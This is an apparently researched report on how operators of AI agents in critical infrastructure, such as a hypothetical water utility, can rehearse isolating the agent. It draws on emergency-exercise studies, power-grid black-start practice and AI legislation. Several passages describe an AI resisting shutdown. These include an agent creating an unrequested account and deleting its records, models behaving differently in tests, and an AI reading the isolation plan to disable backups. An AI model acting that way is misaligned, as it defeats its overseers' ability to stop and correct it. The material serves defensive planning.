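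Written instructions go out of date without anyone noticing. If the utility replaces its control software, the excellent card from the worked example may name a menu that no longer exists. The predicted share of staff who could still isolate the agent after three months then falls from 92 per cent to 20 per cent, and practice with the old card teaches them the wrong steps. The engineer who changes the software should have to check the card before the change goes live.

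The Army's definition of an excellent aid also suggests a test that is easy to run. The utility can hand the card to a recruit who has never isolated the agent and ask for a demonstration at a quiet hour, with an experienced colleague watching but not helping. Any step where the recruit gets stuck needs rewriting. Recruits could also spend their first weeks running the process by hand before they supervise the AI, but this training has to begin while the plant still employs somebody who can teach them.

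## What emergency exercises teach and what they miss

A recruit who isolates the agent with only a card for help is doing a small emergency exercise. It tests whether one person can follow the instructions, but not whether the supervisor would order the stop at night, the technician would answer the phone, or the crew could keep the pumps running. An operator needs other exercises to answer these questions, and the cheapest kind, in which people only talk, leaves many of them unanswered.

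### Four ways to rehearse a stop

*Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) describes the World Health Organization's four types of exercise: the tabletop exercise, the drill of a single task, the functional exercise of one organisation's response, and the full-scale exercise in which several organisations send people and equipment. An operator can run any of these without warning, which changes what the exercise tests.

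| Exercise | What people do | Steps it can test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an invented fault | Deciding, and knowing whom to call | Whether the controls work, and how long each step takes |
| Partial | Carry out one part, such as disabling the AI's account | Cutting off and confirming, or running without the AI | Handovers between teams |
| Full-scale | Carry out the whole response with every organisation involved | Everything from deciding to restarting | Whether anyone would have noticed the fault |
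| Unannounced | Any of these, without warning | Noticing, and reaching people at a bad hour | Faults too dangerous to stage |

The imaginary water utility could hold a tabletop exercise in an afternoon, for a few hours' wages. A facilitator describes the reservoir falling at 2:10 a.m. and asks the supervisor what they would do next. If the supervisor would phone the control-system engineer, but nobody in the room has the engineer's home number, the exercise has revealed a serious fault.

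But the facilitator also has to say what happens when the crew cut off the agent, and has only the inventory to go by. The inventory lists three routes to the pumps, so once the crew have dealt with all three, the facilitator announces that the agent is off and the exercise ends. The contractor's modem, a fourth route missing from the inventory, is still in its cabinet. Discussion can bring out what people know and haven't told one another, but not something that none of them knows.

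A partial drill could find the modem. Staff would have the agent send a harmless command through every connection once a minute, then cut the three routes and watch the pump controller's record. Any command that still arrived must have come by a fourth route. If staff switched the agent off first as a precaution, the drill would miss the modem because the agent would be sending no commands.

Noticing a problem is the hardest step to rehearse, because staff who know when an exercise starts will already be watching their screens. To test whether a crew would spot a bad forecast, someone has to introduce one unannounced during an ordinary shift, preferably on a simulator or where it can do no harm. A few people need to know about the test, including someone who can end it at once, and everyone needs to know a phrase that means a real emergency has begun.

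### What researchers have measured

Much of the research on exercises comes from health services. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies, 65 of them from the United States. Immediately after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. Organisations most often reported that they had found gaps in their plans and had a chance to share lessons. Few studies looked at later effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency, so the review could not establish whether the improvements last.

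Researchers often sort the effects of training into four levels: how people react to it, what they learn, whether they behave differently afterwards and whether results improve. Pek and colleagues applied these levels to 20 studies of full-scale exercises. Fifteen measured learning, for instance by timing tasks or checking how many casualties people assessed correctly, and seven asked participants for their reactions. Only one measured responders' behaviour and deaths among casualties in a real incident, a school shooting in Colorado six months after the exercise. Eleven of the 20 did not mention a debriefing, where participants would discuss what went wrong.

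The evidence on tabletop exercises depends more on opinion. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies with lessons for designing exercises. Ten each evaluated a single exercise, usually a tabletop, and relied largely on surveys of participants and the authors' own reflections. Several of those authors had designed the exercise they were evaluating.

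Participants' approval is easy to obtain. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that, after a tabletop exercise, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a health emergency. They may have been right, but a crew that had spent an afternoon discussing a shutdown would probably also feel better prepared, whether or not it had the modem needed to carry one out.

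Researchers also disagree about how well exercises expose faults. Finding gaps was the most common benefit to organisations in the 2017 review, but *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness in Asia, the Middle East and Africa* reports that participants rated their exercises lowest on this. Both findings can be right, because an organisation can count the gaps it found without knowing how many it missed.

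An operator can use a method from software testing to estimate how many faults an exercise missed. Before the exercise, somebody plants a few harmless faults, such as an old phone number on the contact list, and records them. If the crew find three of five planted faults and 12 real ones, they have probably found about three-fifths of the real faults too. That suggests about 20 real faults in total (12 ÷ 0.6), with eight still undiscovered. Five planted faults give only a rough estimate, and it will be too low if the real faults are harder to find than the planted ones.

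Exercises would teach more if researchers and organisations built on earlier ones. *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* (Beerens and Tehler, 2016) identified 43 papers on how to evaluate exercises. According to *Improving disaster response evaluations* (Beerens, 2021), more than half of them did not refer to any previous exercise or incident, and most gave no evidence that their evaluation method worked. Beerens found similar weaknesses in reports by Dutch emergency services. These reports often treated each exercise as a separate event, so a reader can't tell whether a crew failed at the same step the year before.

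### Two rehearsals before the Manchester Arena bombing

In March 2017 health services in Manchester held two exercises a week apart. In the first, a tabletop exercise called Elsa, 108 people, mainly commanders, talked through a new plan for sharing casualties among hospitals. In the second, Socrates, staff responded in real time to an imaginary attack on Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment. The health services used the plan they had rehearsed in March.

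Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise felt better prepared by their training than the other 50. The groups clearly differed on only this one of 18 comparisons. Both groups rated their own performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94 on average, and were equally clear about their roles.

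The evidence that exercises improved the response comes from a survey of volunteers about their own work, so the researchers overstate it when they call it "strong objective evidence". The survey could also have missed a real benefit, because people who had rehearsed helped colleagues who had not, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular changes. Hospitals had found problems with blood supplies during the exercise and fixed them before the attack. One clinician had learned to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and did so that night. Ambulance controllers did not have to call around to ask how many patients each hospital could take, because the plan had already set the numbers and the hospitals had tested them.

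In the survey, discussing an emergency response and practising it also seemed to have different effects. Of the 20 people who had taken part only in Socrates, 19 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who had attended only Elsa. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the tabletop was mainly for commanders, who had different jobs on the night.

Socrates used the Emergo Train System, a simple simulation that represents patients with magnetic figures on boards. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*, concluded that such simulations can teach many of the same things as full-scale exercises, at much lower cost and with less disruption. Participants still have to make decisions under time pressure with limited beds and staff. A control-room crew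 could similarly use a simple simulator to practise taking over from an AI. They would still need the real equipment to test whether the isolation command works, because a simulator includes only the connections its builders knew about.

### Plans that reassure without preparing anyone

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that organisations write some emergency plans mainly to persuade outsiders that they have a danger under control. He called these plans "fantasy documents". They promise more than anyone can deliver, so they are no help in an emergency.

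One of Clarke's examples is the oil industry's plan for a spill in Alaska. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* gives the plan's figures. Of 4,000 barrels spilled, 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000 and another 1,000 would disperse. Crews would then recover 1,500 of the 1,600 barrels that reached the shore, leaving only 100 barrels, or 2.5 per cent of the spill. Clarke would call recovering 20 per cent a success, and he writes that nobody has ever done so on open water. The planners had taken figures from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to a large spill.

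A shutdown plan could go wrong in the same way. An IT department that has restarted its e-mail server many times might copy the procedure for an AI agent, including the estimate of ten minutes. But unlike the e-mail server, the agent has a second route to the pumps, and staff have to fill the reservoir by hand while the agent is off. Planners can check each time estimate by asking when somebody last achieved it and on what equipment, and treat it as a guess if nobody can answer.

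In a review of Clarke's book, Guillén (2001) noted that Clarke wavers between claiming that fantasy documents change nothing and claiming that they make matters worse because people who believe in them become less careful. Guillén suspected that the second claim was true but wanted better evidence for it. He also pointed out that Clarke describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm.

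The same doubt applies to the reports that follow an emergency. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that officials often produce "lessons learned" documents to prove they have done something, whether or not anyone has learned anything.

### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

In October 2016, Britain held Cygnus, a three-day exercise for an influenza pandemic. Its report stated plainly that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", according to Peters in the local-government magazine The MJ.

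According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons in June 2020, more than three years later and several months into a real pandemic. Scotland had not completed eight of 22 recommendations when Covid-19 arrived, including work on social care capacity and on fitting protective equipment. Exercises between 2003 and 2016 had repeatedly raised the same problems, such as testing, contact tracing and spare capacity in hospitals and care homes.

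The Inquiry gives several reasons. Officials paused the work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, although the Inquiry thinks they would have missed their 2018 deadline anyway. People who knew about the lessons changed jobs. Departments wrote long plans and guidance instead of building what the plans required, and used jargon that disguised unfinished tasks. This last finding resembles Clarke's argument, except that here the fantasy plans came after an honest exercise.

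Secrecy made it easier to leave the work undone. The Inquiry heard that central government had withheld the lessons from local government, even though councils are responsible for much of social care. They couldn't fix a problem they hadn't heard about, or complain that nobody else was fixing it.

In the government's defence, ministers told the Inquiry that preparations for leaving the European Union had brought in about 15,000 extra staff, some of whom could later work on the pandemic, and had improved knowledge of medical supplies. Although the count of unfinished lessons doesn't measure how many lives finishing them would have saved, it shows that an exercise can succeed as a test and still change very little.

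For an operator, the number of faults repaired matters more than the number found. If all faults are equally serious, an exercise that reveals 22 and leads to eight repairs does less good than a smaller one that reveals ten and leads to nine. Operators may therefore do better to run a short drill every few months, and fix what it finds, than to hold one large exercise that reveals more faults than they have time to fix.

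The Inquiry recommends that British governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan that says who will do what within six months. As of its June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) had not marked this recommendation as closed. An operator could adopt the same deadlines internally and also require the crew to repeat the step that failed, because a manager can tick off "update contact list" without anybody phoning the numbers on it.

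### Causing failures on purpose

Some software companies rehearse emergencies on the live service their customers are using. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are at their desks. This gives engineers a strong reason to make sure the service can run without any one server.

Google has run a programme of disaster recovery tests since 2006. Engineers disconnect real systems or declare an imaginary catastrophe, such as an earthquake that cuts off the head office, and watch how the rest of the company copes. Kripa Krishnan, who managed the programme, describes one test in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). A data centre had supposedly lost power for a long time and needed more diesel for its generators. Staff did not know how to get such a large emergency purchase approved, a problem that inspecting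 the generators would not have revealed. They found a colleague willing to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

Google limits the damage a test can do. Its engineers explain in the book *Chaos Engineering* (2020) that a test must not push the service for outside users below its promised standard, and that a real emergency takes priority over a staged one. Teams also have little reason to test a known weakness, because they would learn more by fixing it first and then testing the repair.

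Tests can still go wrong. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's book on how it runs its services, describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to see what depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company had lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test, but their method of restoring access failed because they had never tested it properly. They restored access another way within an hour. Google now tests its method of restoring access before starting a large test. An operator that plans to switch off its AI for practice should first make sure that it can switch the AI on again.

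The same book describes a practice that suits AI especially well. Chubby, a Google system that helps other programs coordinate their work, had become so reliable that engineers built services that could not function without it, and those services failed when it did. Its team set a target for Chubby's availability. In any quarter when Chubby exceeds the target, they deliberately switch it off for a while, which exposes any service that depends on it too heavily.

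An operator could set a similar target for its AI. Suppose the water utility wants the agent available 99 per cent of the time, which allows 21.6 hours without it in a 90-day quarter. If ordinary faults have used up 3.6 hours, staff switch the agent off for the other 18, spread over several shifts. The crew then gets practice even in a quarter when the agent has few faults. The target applies only to the agent, so customers should have water throughout.

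Physical services can't copy everything software companies do. Google can send a user's request to another data centre, but a town usually has only one set of water mains, and a chemical plant that halts for a test has to go through a dangerous startup afterwards. It makes sense for a water utility to start by isolating only the AI, at one pumping station out of twelve, on a mild day with a full reservoir and an extra technician on site. If that goes well, the utility can try two stations, then a night shift. Grid companies can't black out a country for practice, so they have had to find other ways to rehearse.

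Even frequent live tests cover only the failures that somebody chose to stage, and Facebook had never staged the one behind its 2021 outage.

### Exercises about AI

The US government has held two emergency exercises about AI with companies, federal agencies and international partners, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In the first, in June 2024, more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia to discuss a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, CISA announced.

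Exercises like these are good for working out who should tell whom about an attack, and in what order. The participants came from many organisations that would have to share information quickly. But both were tabletop exercises, so nobody had to stop a running system or keep a service going without it. Putting fifty experts in a conference room also doesn't test how the two people on a utility's night shift would cope.

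*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines the more extreme danger of a general-purpose AI that people can no longer adequately restrain, with possibly catastrophic results. It found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among AI companies' safety frameworks on how to escalate one. It recommends that developers write down their escalation procedures and train with them regularly.

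A tabletop exercise can help set the missing threshold. The facilitator reveals the incident one stage at a time. First the agent creates an account nobody asked for, then it uses the account, and then it deletes the record of doing so. At each stage, everyone privately writes down whether they would order a stop. If the supervisor would stop the agent at the first stage and the manager only at the third, they have found a disagreement that could delay a real shutdown by hours. They can settle it that afternoon and test the new rule in a drill.

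Rehearsing against an AI that resists is harder. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in real use, so an agent that stops obediently in a drill may not stop in a real emergency. As a partial solution, a security specialist can play the agent, using only the agent's accounts and connections, and try to keep control of the pumps while the crew try to cut off that access. The specialist will probably find the modem, but may not think of everything a capable model would.

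Such an exercise should also continue after the agent is isolated. In his framework for loss-of-control incidents, Gruetzemacher separates containing an AI from removing the threat it poses, and warns that people who lift the containment too early may face the same threat again. He suggests bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. If the exercise ends at isolation, the crew never practises deciding when it is safe to reconnect while managers press them to stop running the service by hand.

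When Anthropic withdrew two Claude models in June 2026, customers went through something close to an unannounced full-scale exercise, though only of the steps after the cut-off. Staff on duty had not prepared for it, unlike participants in a planned exercise. Operators that used the models can still learn from their records, which should show when staff first realised the model had gone, what they switched to and which jobs failed overnight.

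## How power grids keep the ability to restart from a blackout

Most grid control room staff will never have to restart a grid from total blackout, a process called black start. Their employers must still make sure they could, and in North America detailed rules set out how. Black start is one of the best examples of an industry maintaining an emergency skill that most of its staff will never use. Two winter storms and one real blackout show that a company can follow such rules and still have generators that fail when it needs them.

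### From one generator to a whole grid

Most large power stations need electricity to start, and after a total blackout the grid cannot supply it. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, describes a black-start unit as a generator designed to start without power from the grid. It might be a hydroelectric turbine, which needs water and enough power to open a gate, or a gas turbine with a small diesel generator beside it.

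Staff open switches across the dead network so that nothing reconnects too early. They then use the black-start unit to energise a line to a power station that can't start alone. FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) calls this line the cranking path. The voltage on a long line can rise too high when nothing is drawing power from it, and protective devices may then switch the line off, so staff have to watch the voltage as they extend the path.

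Next, they reconnect customers in small blocks. Supply and demand have to match almost exactly, and one generator has little stored energy to cover a mismatch. Just after staff connect a block, the frequency of the current falls at a rate of about

hertz per second = *f* × *P* ÷ (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the size of the block and *S* is the generator's capacity. *H* is how many seconds the generator could run at full output on the energy stored in its spinning parts. For a 100-megawatt generator with an *H* of 3 on a 50-hertz grid, a 5-megawatt block makes the frequency fall by 0.4 hertz a second. European grids start disconnecting customers automatically at about 49 hertz, so the generator has about 2.4 seconds to respond. With a 20-megawatt block, it has 0.6 seconds.

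Staff can't be sure how much power a block will draw. After hours without power, heaters, fridges and pumps all switch on together, and a district that normally uses 5 megawatts may draw far more. Engineers call this surge cold load pickup. Several Texas grid companies emphasise it in their own training because managing the high currents takes close attention. The simulator at ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, includes the surge but may not reproduce it realistically, especially for a blackout in extreme cold.

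The resulting small working grid is called an island. One generator has to hold the island's frequency steady while the others share the load. Few generators do this on an ordinary day, and one Texas grid company told FERC and NERC that it had had trouble with some whose operators were unfamiliar with the task. Finally, staff join the islands by closing a switch between them. They first match the frequency, voltage and timing of the current on both sides, because closing the switch at the wrong moment can damage equipment and black out both islands.

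The people restarting a grid are often many kilometres apart. A crew at a substation may have to close a switch by hand while someone at the power station watches the frequency, so each needs to hear from the other before acting. Ordinary phone and internet services may fail because they need the electricity the crews are trying to restore. Substation controls run on batteries, most of which last about eight hours, according to NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025).

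### The North American timetable

Two NERC standards govern this work. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005-3) covers the companies that run the grid and the generators. EOP-006-3 covers the regional coordinators who oversee them, and NERC requires each to hold two drills, exercises or simulations a year.

| Task | How often | Who must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Review the restoration plan and send it to the coordinator | Every year | Grid company |
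| Check by simulation, testing or study of a real event that the plan would work | Every 5 years | Grid company |
| Start each black-start unit with no support from the grid | Every 3 years | Generator company |
| Train control-room staff in restoration | Every year | Grid company and coordinator |
| Give at least two hours' training to staff who start the units | Every 2 years | Generator company |
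| Give at least two hours' training to field crews with unusual switching tasks | Every 2 years | Grid and distribution companies |
| Hold a drill, exercise or simulation | Twice a year | Coordinator, with the companies it calls on |

The plan must name every black-start unit and cranking path, and both the main and backup control rooms must have a copy. The grid company also needs a written agreement or an agreed procedure with the owner of each unit. If a unit loses some of its black-start ability, the owner has 24 hours to report it.

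Two hours of training every two years is very little, given how quickly accuracy faded in the skill-decay studies. A plant worker with only this minimum training would therefore depend heavily on the written starting procedure, which the standard also requires. Most companies in NERC's 2025 study did more than the minimum and trained their black-start staff every year. One Texas company runs two or three extra tests a year so that its staff, including new recruits, get more practice.

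ERCOT's tests follow the steps of a real restoration. Every year, each unit has to start without outside power. Every three years it has to energise a line and supply some demand, and every five years it has to start the largest motor that the next power station needs. An operator could test its fallback for an AI system in similar stages, running the easier stages more often than the disruptive ones.

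### Britain sets a time limit

NERC's standards specify how companies must prepare, but they set no deadline for restoring power. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand within five days from 31 December 2026, according to its *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024). Because the 24-hour target applies to each region, NESO can't meet it by restoring the big English cities and leaving Scotland without power.

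The limit gives everyone a standard to measure a plan against, whereas a company could complete every drill on NERC's timetable without knowing whether a restoration would take one day or six. But NESO can't test the whole British plan without blacking out the country, so it has to rely on partial tests and on what companies tell it. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* asks owners of transmission lines whether they are confident that they could start at least two local restoration plans in each region within two and a half hours, and why. Their explanations are more useful than their stated confidence, as ISACA's survey about stopping AI showed.

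The government announced the standard in April 2021, according to the British energy regulator Ofgem (2024), so companies have had more than five years to prepare. Some supporting rules will still be late. A proposed change to the technical rules on restoration plans will not reach Ofgem until late spring 2027, although NESO says having it in place by the deadline would be ideal but is not critical.

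### Texas in February 2021: most of the spare generators were in trouble

In February 2021 a winter storm disabled power stations and gas supplies across Texas. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half the state's record winter demand, was out of service, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). To keep the rest of the grid running, control-room staff ordered power companies to cut off customers. The cuts across Texas and the south-central United States reached 23,418 megawatts, the largest deliberate disconnection in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died.

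The grid came within minutes of a total collapse. ERCOT reported that the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz, instead of the normal 60, for more than four minutes early on 15 February. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, protective devices would have started disconnecting more generators, which could have brought down the rest.

ERCOT would then have needed its 28 black-start units, all of which used gas as their main fuel. But about 23 of them (82 per cent) had an outage, a loss of output or a similar problem at some point during the storm, according to the news report *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas*. These problems may not have all happened at once, and a unit with reduced output might still have started another power station. Since the total blackout never came, nobody knows whether the remaining units would have been enough. Texas also can't count on importing power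 from neighbouring grids to restart its own.

Gas supply was a weakness for all these units. Most gas production and processing plants in Texas run on electricity from the grid, so a blackout could cut off the gas that generators need to restore power. Some units keep oil on site as a second fuel, with a supply that often lasts three or four days, but at least one still needs gas to start. ERCOT told FERC and NERC that its simulations had confirmed it had enough black-start units, but those simulations assumed that gas would keep flowing throughout a blackout.

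The same problem appeared on a larger scale in December 2022. There was again no total blackout, but Winter Storm Elliott caused outages at more than 150 black-start units in the eastern United States, with a combined capacity of about 19,000 megawatts. About three-quarters of these units ran on gas.

After that storm, NERC and its regional bodies studied grids outside Texas and found that companies often prepared for cold weather and for black start separately. Simulator training didn't appear to include a blackout in extreme cold. Few of the units that could run on a second fuel had been tested starting on it, and 42 per cent of the 79 companies that answered lacked a firm contract for gas supply, gas transport or both. A unit that passed its three-yearly test on a mild day with plenty of gas could therefore still fail on a very cold night when gas is short, which is when a blackout is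 most likely.

Neither study was an enforcement investigation, and the recommendations are voluntary, but some companies have changed their practices. One company recorded about 100 problems with its black-start unit during the Texas storm and made changes to prevent them from recurring. ERCOT planned to require proof that units with a second fuel could start on it.

### Spain and Portugal in April 2025: a restart that worked

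The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after 12:30 p.m. on 28 April 2025. In the final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid companies, a 49-member expert panel blamed a combination of causes, including unstable voltage and the rapid loss of generators. Automatic devices disconnected the two countries from the rest of Europe before the collapse could spread.

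Staff started building islands around generators that could start alone, relying heavily on hydroelectric stations. They also took power from France and Morocco to energise lines inwards from the borders as well as outwards from the islands. Spain had eight islands running by 3:30 p.m., according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 12:22 a.m., just under 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 4 a.m. By 7 a.m., Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid company, had restored 99.95 per cent of demand, which would have comfortably met the British time limit.

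Some black-start units failed during the restart, as heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports, and some lines repeatedly switched off automatically. Crews could continue because they had several power islands and neighbouring grids that still had power.

Three generators that each start only 70 per cent of the time are a better plan than one that starts 90 per cent of the time, because at least one of the three will start 97 per cent of the time if their failures are independent. But if all three burn gas from one pipeline that fails 20 per cent of the time, the figure drops to 78 per cent. Texas had more black-start units than Spain had islands, but its units all relied mainly on the same fuel.

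The Iberian restart is the best evidence here that people can carry out a rarely used procedure across two whole countries. It doesn't show how much their training contributed, because they also had hydroelectric stations and help from abroad, and they began on a spring afternoon. In its summary of the final report, the trade publication Digital Substation calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years and after significant changes to a generator's voltage control or protection.

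### What an AI operator can copy

An operator of an AI system could use the grid's rule about naming resources almost unchanged. The imaginary water utility's plan would name the technicians who can run the pumps by hand and the stations each of them knows. If a technician leaves or a selector switch jams, somebody would have to tell the control room within 24 hours. Otherwise the supervisor might only find out during a shutdown.

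The way companies test black-start units is just as useful. The generator has to start without support from the grid, as it would in a real blackout. The utility would similarly test its fallback with the AI agent's forecasts, schedules and data all disconnected. Some backups are less independent than they appear. One company told FERC and NERC that its black-start unit can't start without electricity from a power company, although it can draw that electricity from more than one grid.

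Grid companies also use contracts to keep generators ready for a restart. A generator's ability to start without power from the grid is worth almost nothing on an ordinary day, so its owner has little reason to maintain it unless somebody pays. ERCOT buys this service from generator owners, and recently lengthened its contracts from two years to three to give them more certainty. Even so, fewer units have applied over time. The water utility could pay technicians an allowance for passing a manual-control drill, and pay recently retired staff, like those who helped Norsk Hydro, to remain available.

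Joint drills bring together people who may otherwise never deal with one another. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ERCOT let companies join its annual simulation remotely. Some participants found this more realistic because they had to communicate as they would in a real blackout, while others missed meeting their counterparts in person. The utility could do both by first holding a meeting to introduce everyone, then running a drill in which the supervisor, the technician and the AI provider are in different places and can communicate only by phone.

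Grid companies have been less consistent in preparing to work without their normal tools. Most of the Texas companies have satellite phones or priority access to the telephone network. But in the rest of the United States, only one black-start unit in NERC's study had a satellite link to its main fuel supplier. The others relied mostly on landlines, e-mail and web services. One Texas company keeps its emergency contact list both in its written procedures and on another firm's cloud service. Staff can use the online copy at home during a snowstorm, but they may not be able to open it in a blackout. An AI operator that plans to cut its own network also needs a written copy.

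### Where the comparison breaks down

Black start restores a service that has already stopped. A blackout is obvious, and nobody hesitates to end one. Black start therefore offers little guidance on the first half of an AI shutdown, when staff have to recognise a fault and then accept some harm to stop it.

The power cuts in Texas match those steps more closely. Control-room staff had to cut off millions of people, knowing it would hurt them, to prevent something worse. They could order the cuts because they already had the authority, and power companies had procedures for carrying them out. Automatic devices also disconnect customers within seconds if the grid's frequency falls too far. The same combination of human authority and automatic trips suits isolating an AI system.

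Isolating an AI system is also easier than black start in that the phones, lights and computers usually still work afterwards. The utility doesn't need satellite phones to switch off a forecasting program unless its plan involves cutting the network that carries its phones.

The pace of change in AI systems is a bigger difficulty for an operator. A generator that started last spring will probably start this spring if its owner has maintained it. But an AI system that its provider updates every month would go through 36 versions between tests held three years apart, and each update could add a connection that staff have never tested. The operator can partly address this by also testing after changes, as Digital Substation recommends for generators. NERC's standard similarly requires a grid company to submit a new restoration plan before making a permanent change that affects the plan. The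 AI operator could delay each update until somebody has repeated the isolation test, but only if the provider lets it choose when to update.

Grids change too, though more slowly. The New York Power Authority plans to close small gas plants in New York City, some of which help restart the grid after a blackout, and will have to find replacements. A restart plan can therefore become outdated even when the physics behind it has not changed.

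Unlike a storm, an attacker can deliberately disable backups. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 scheduled backup power supplies to shut off. An AI system working against its controllers could do something similar if it could read the isolation plan or control the equipment listed in it. NERC lets control rooms keep their restoration plan in electronic form, but the operator of an AI system would do better to keep the isolation plan on paper and the final cut-off on a switch that the AI can't reach. A storm is still a fair comparison for ordinary faults, such as a bad forecast or a broken sensor.

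The grid also has a regional coordinator who approves the restart plans, runs the drills and can require companies to attend. Nobody has that role for an AI agent whose model, servers and network belong to three different companies, and the water utility can't order any of them to attend a drill.

Grid companies face the same difficulty with their gas suppliers, whom the coordinators don't control. Texas gas companies told FERC and NERC that they worried about sharing operating data, and others attributed this reluctance to competition between the companies. When gas runs short, state rules put households ahead of every power station, with no exception for black-start units. A gas company following those rules could cut off the generator needed to restore power to its own equipment and to those households.

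An AI provider is in much the same position as the gas company, because the operator depends on it in an emergency but has no authority over it. The water utility can ask for a contract that includes an emergency number, notice of updates and one joint drill a year. If the provider refuses, the utility should rehearse the shutdown assuming that nobody at the provider will answer the phone.

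## What laws and standards require of people and machines

Lawmakers can require a device that stops an AI system, give somebody the authority to order a stop, or require people to practise stopping it. Most AI laws and bills so far deal with the first two, so a water utility that wants its AI provider to join a drill will get little help from the law. Practice is compulsory for airline pilots and nuclear control room staff, and to a lesser extent at firms that trade by algorithm.

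### The EU AI Act: a stop button and a trained person

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to spot anomalies, guard against trusting the system too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

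The "safe state" in Article 14 refers to the AI system, and the service may still be unsafe. For example, a pump-scheduling agent can halt safely while the reservoir continues to empty.

Article 26 requires the operator, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. If this rule applied to a plant like Yokkaichi, and staff there had to phone a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, that would be good evidence that their employer was breaking it. An operator that has reason to think a system endangers people must also suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. The fine for a large company that breaks these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

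Of these AI laws, Article 26 comes closest to requiring shutdown readiness. But it doesn't define competence, set an interval for refresher training or require anybody to demonstrate a stop, and it leaves operators free to organise oversight as they like. An operator could argue that a one-hour course in 2028 still counts as training in 2033. The article also doesn't require staff to be able to run the service after suspending the AI.

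The high-risk list includes safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. Lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether the imaginary utility's agent qualifies. The agent's job is to save money on electricity, which is not a safety function, but the Act's definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people's health, and a failure that emptied a reservoir might do that.

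These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until somebody significantly changes its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs its agent in 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 26.

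### What Montana took out of its law

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, mainly limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computers. It also has a section on critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. As introduced, the bill would have required operators of such infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.

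The enacted version does not contain that requirement. Instead, an operator must develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking account of a recognised framework such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's framework recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate a system that performs badly, and making sure people understand who is responsible for doing so. A conscientious operator in Montana would therefore have a plan for shutting down its AI, but another could consider the recommendation, leave such a plan out of its policy and still argue that it had obeyed the law.

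### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two incidents as reasons for the bill: the break-in at Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the government "had to awkwardly use an export law".

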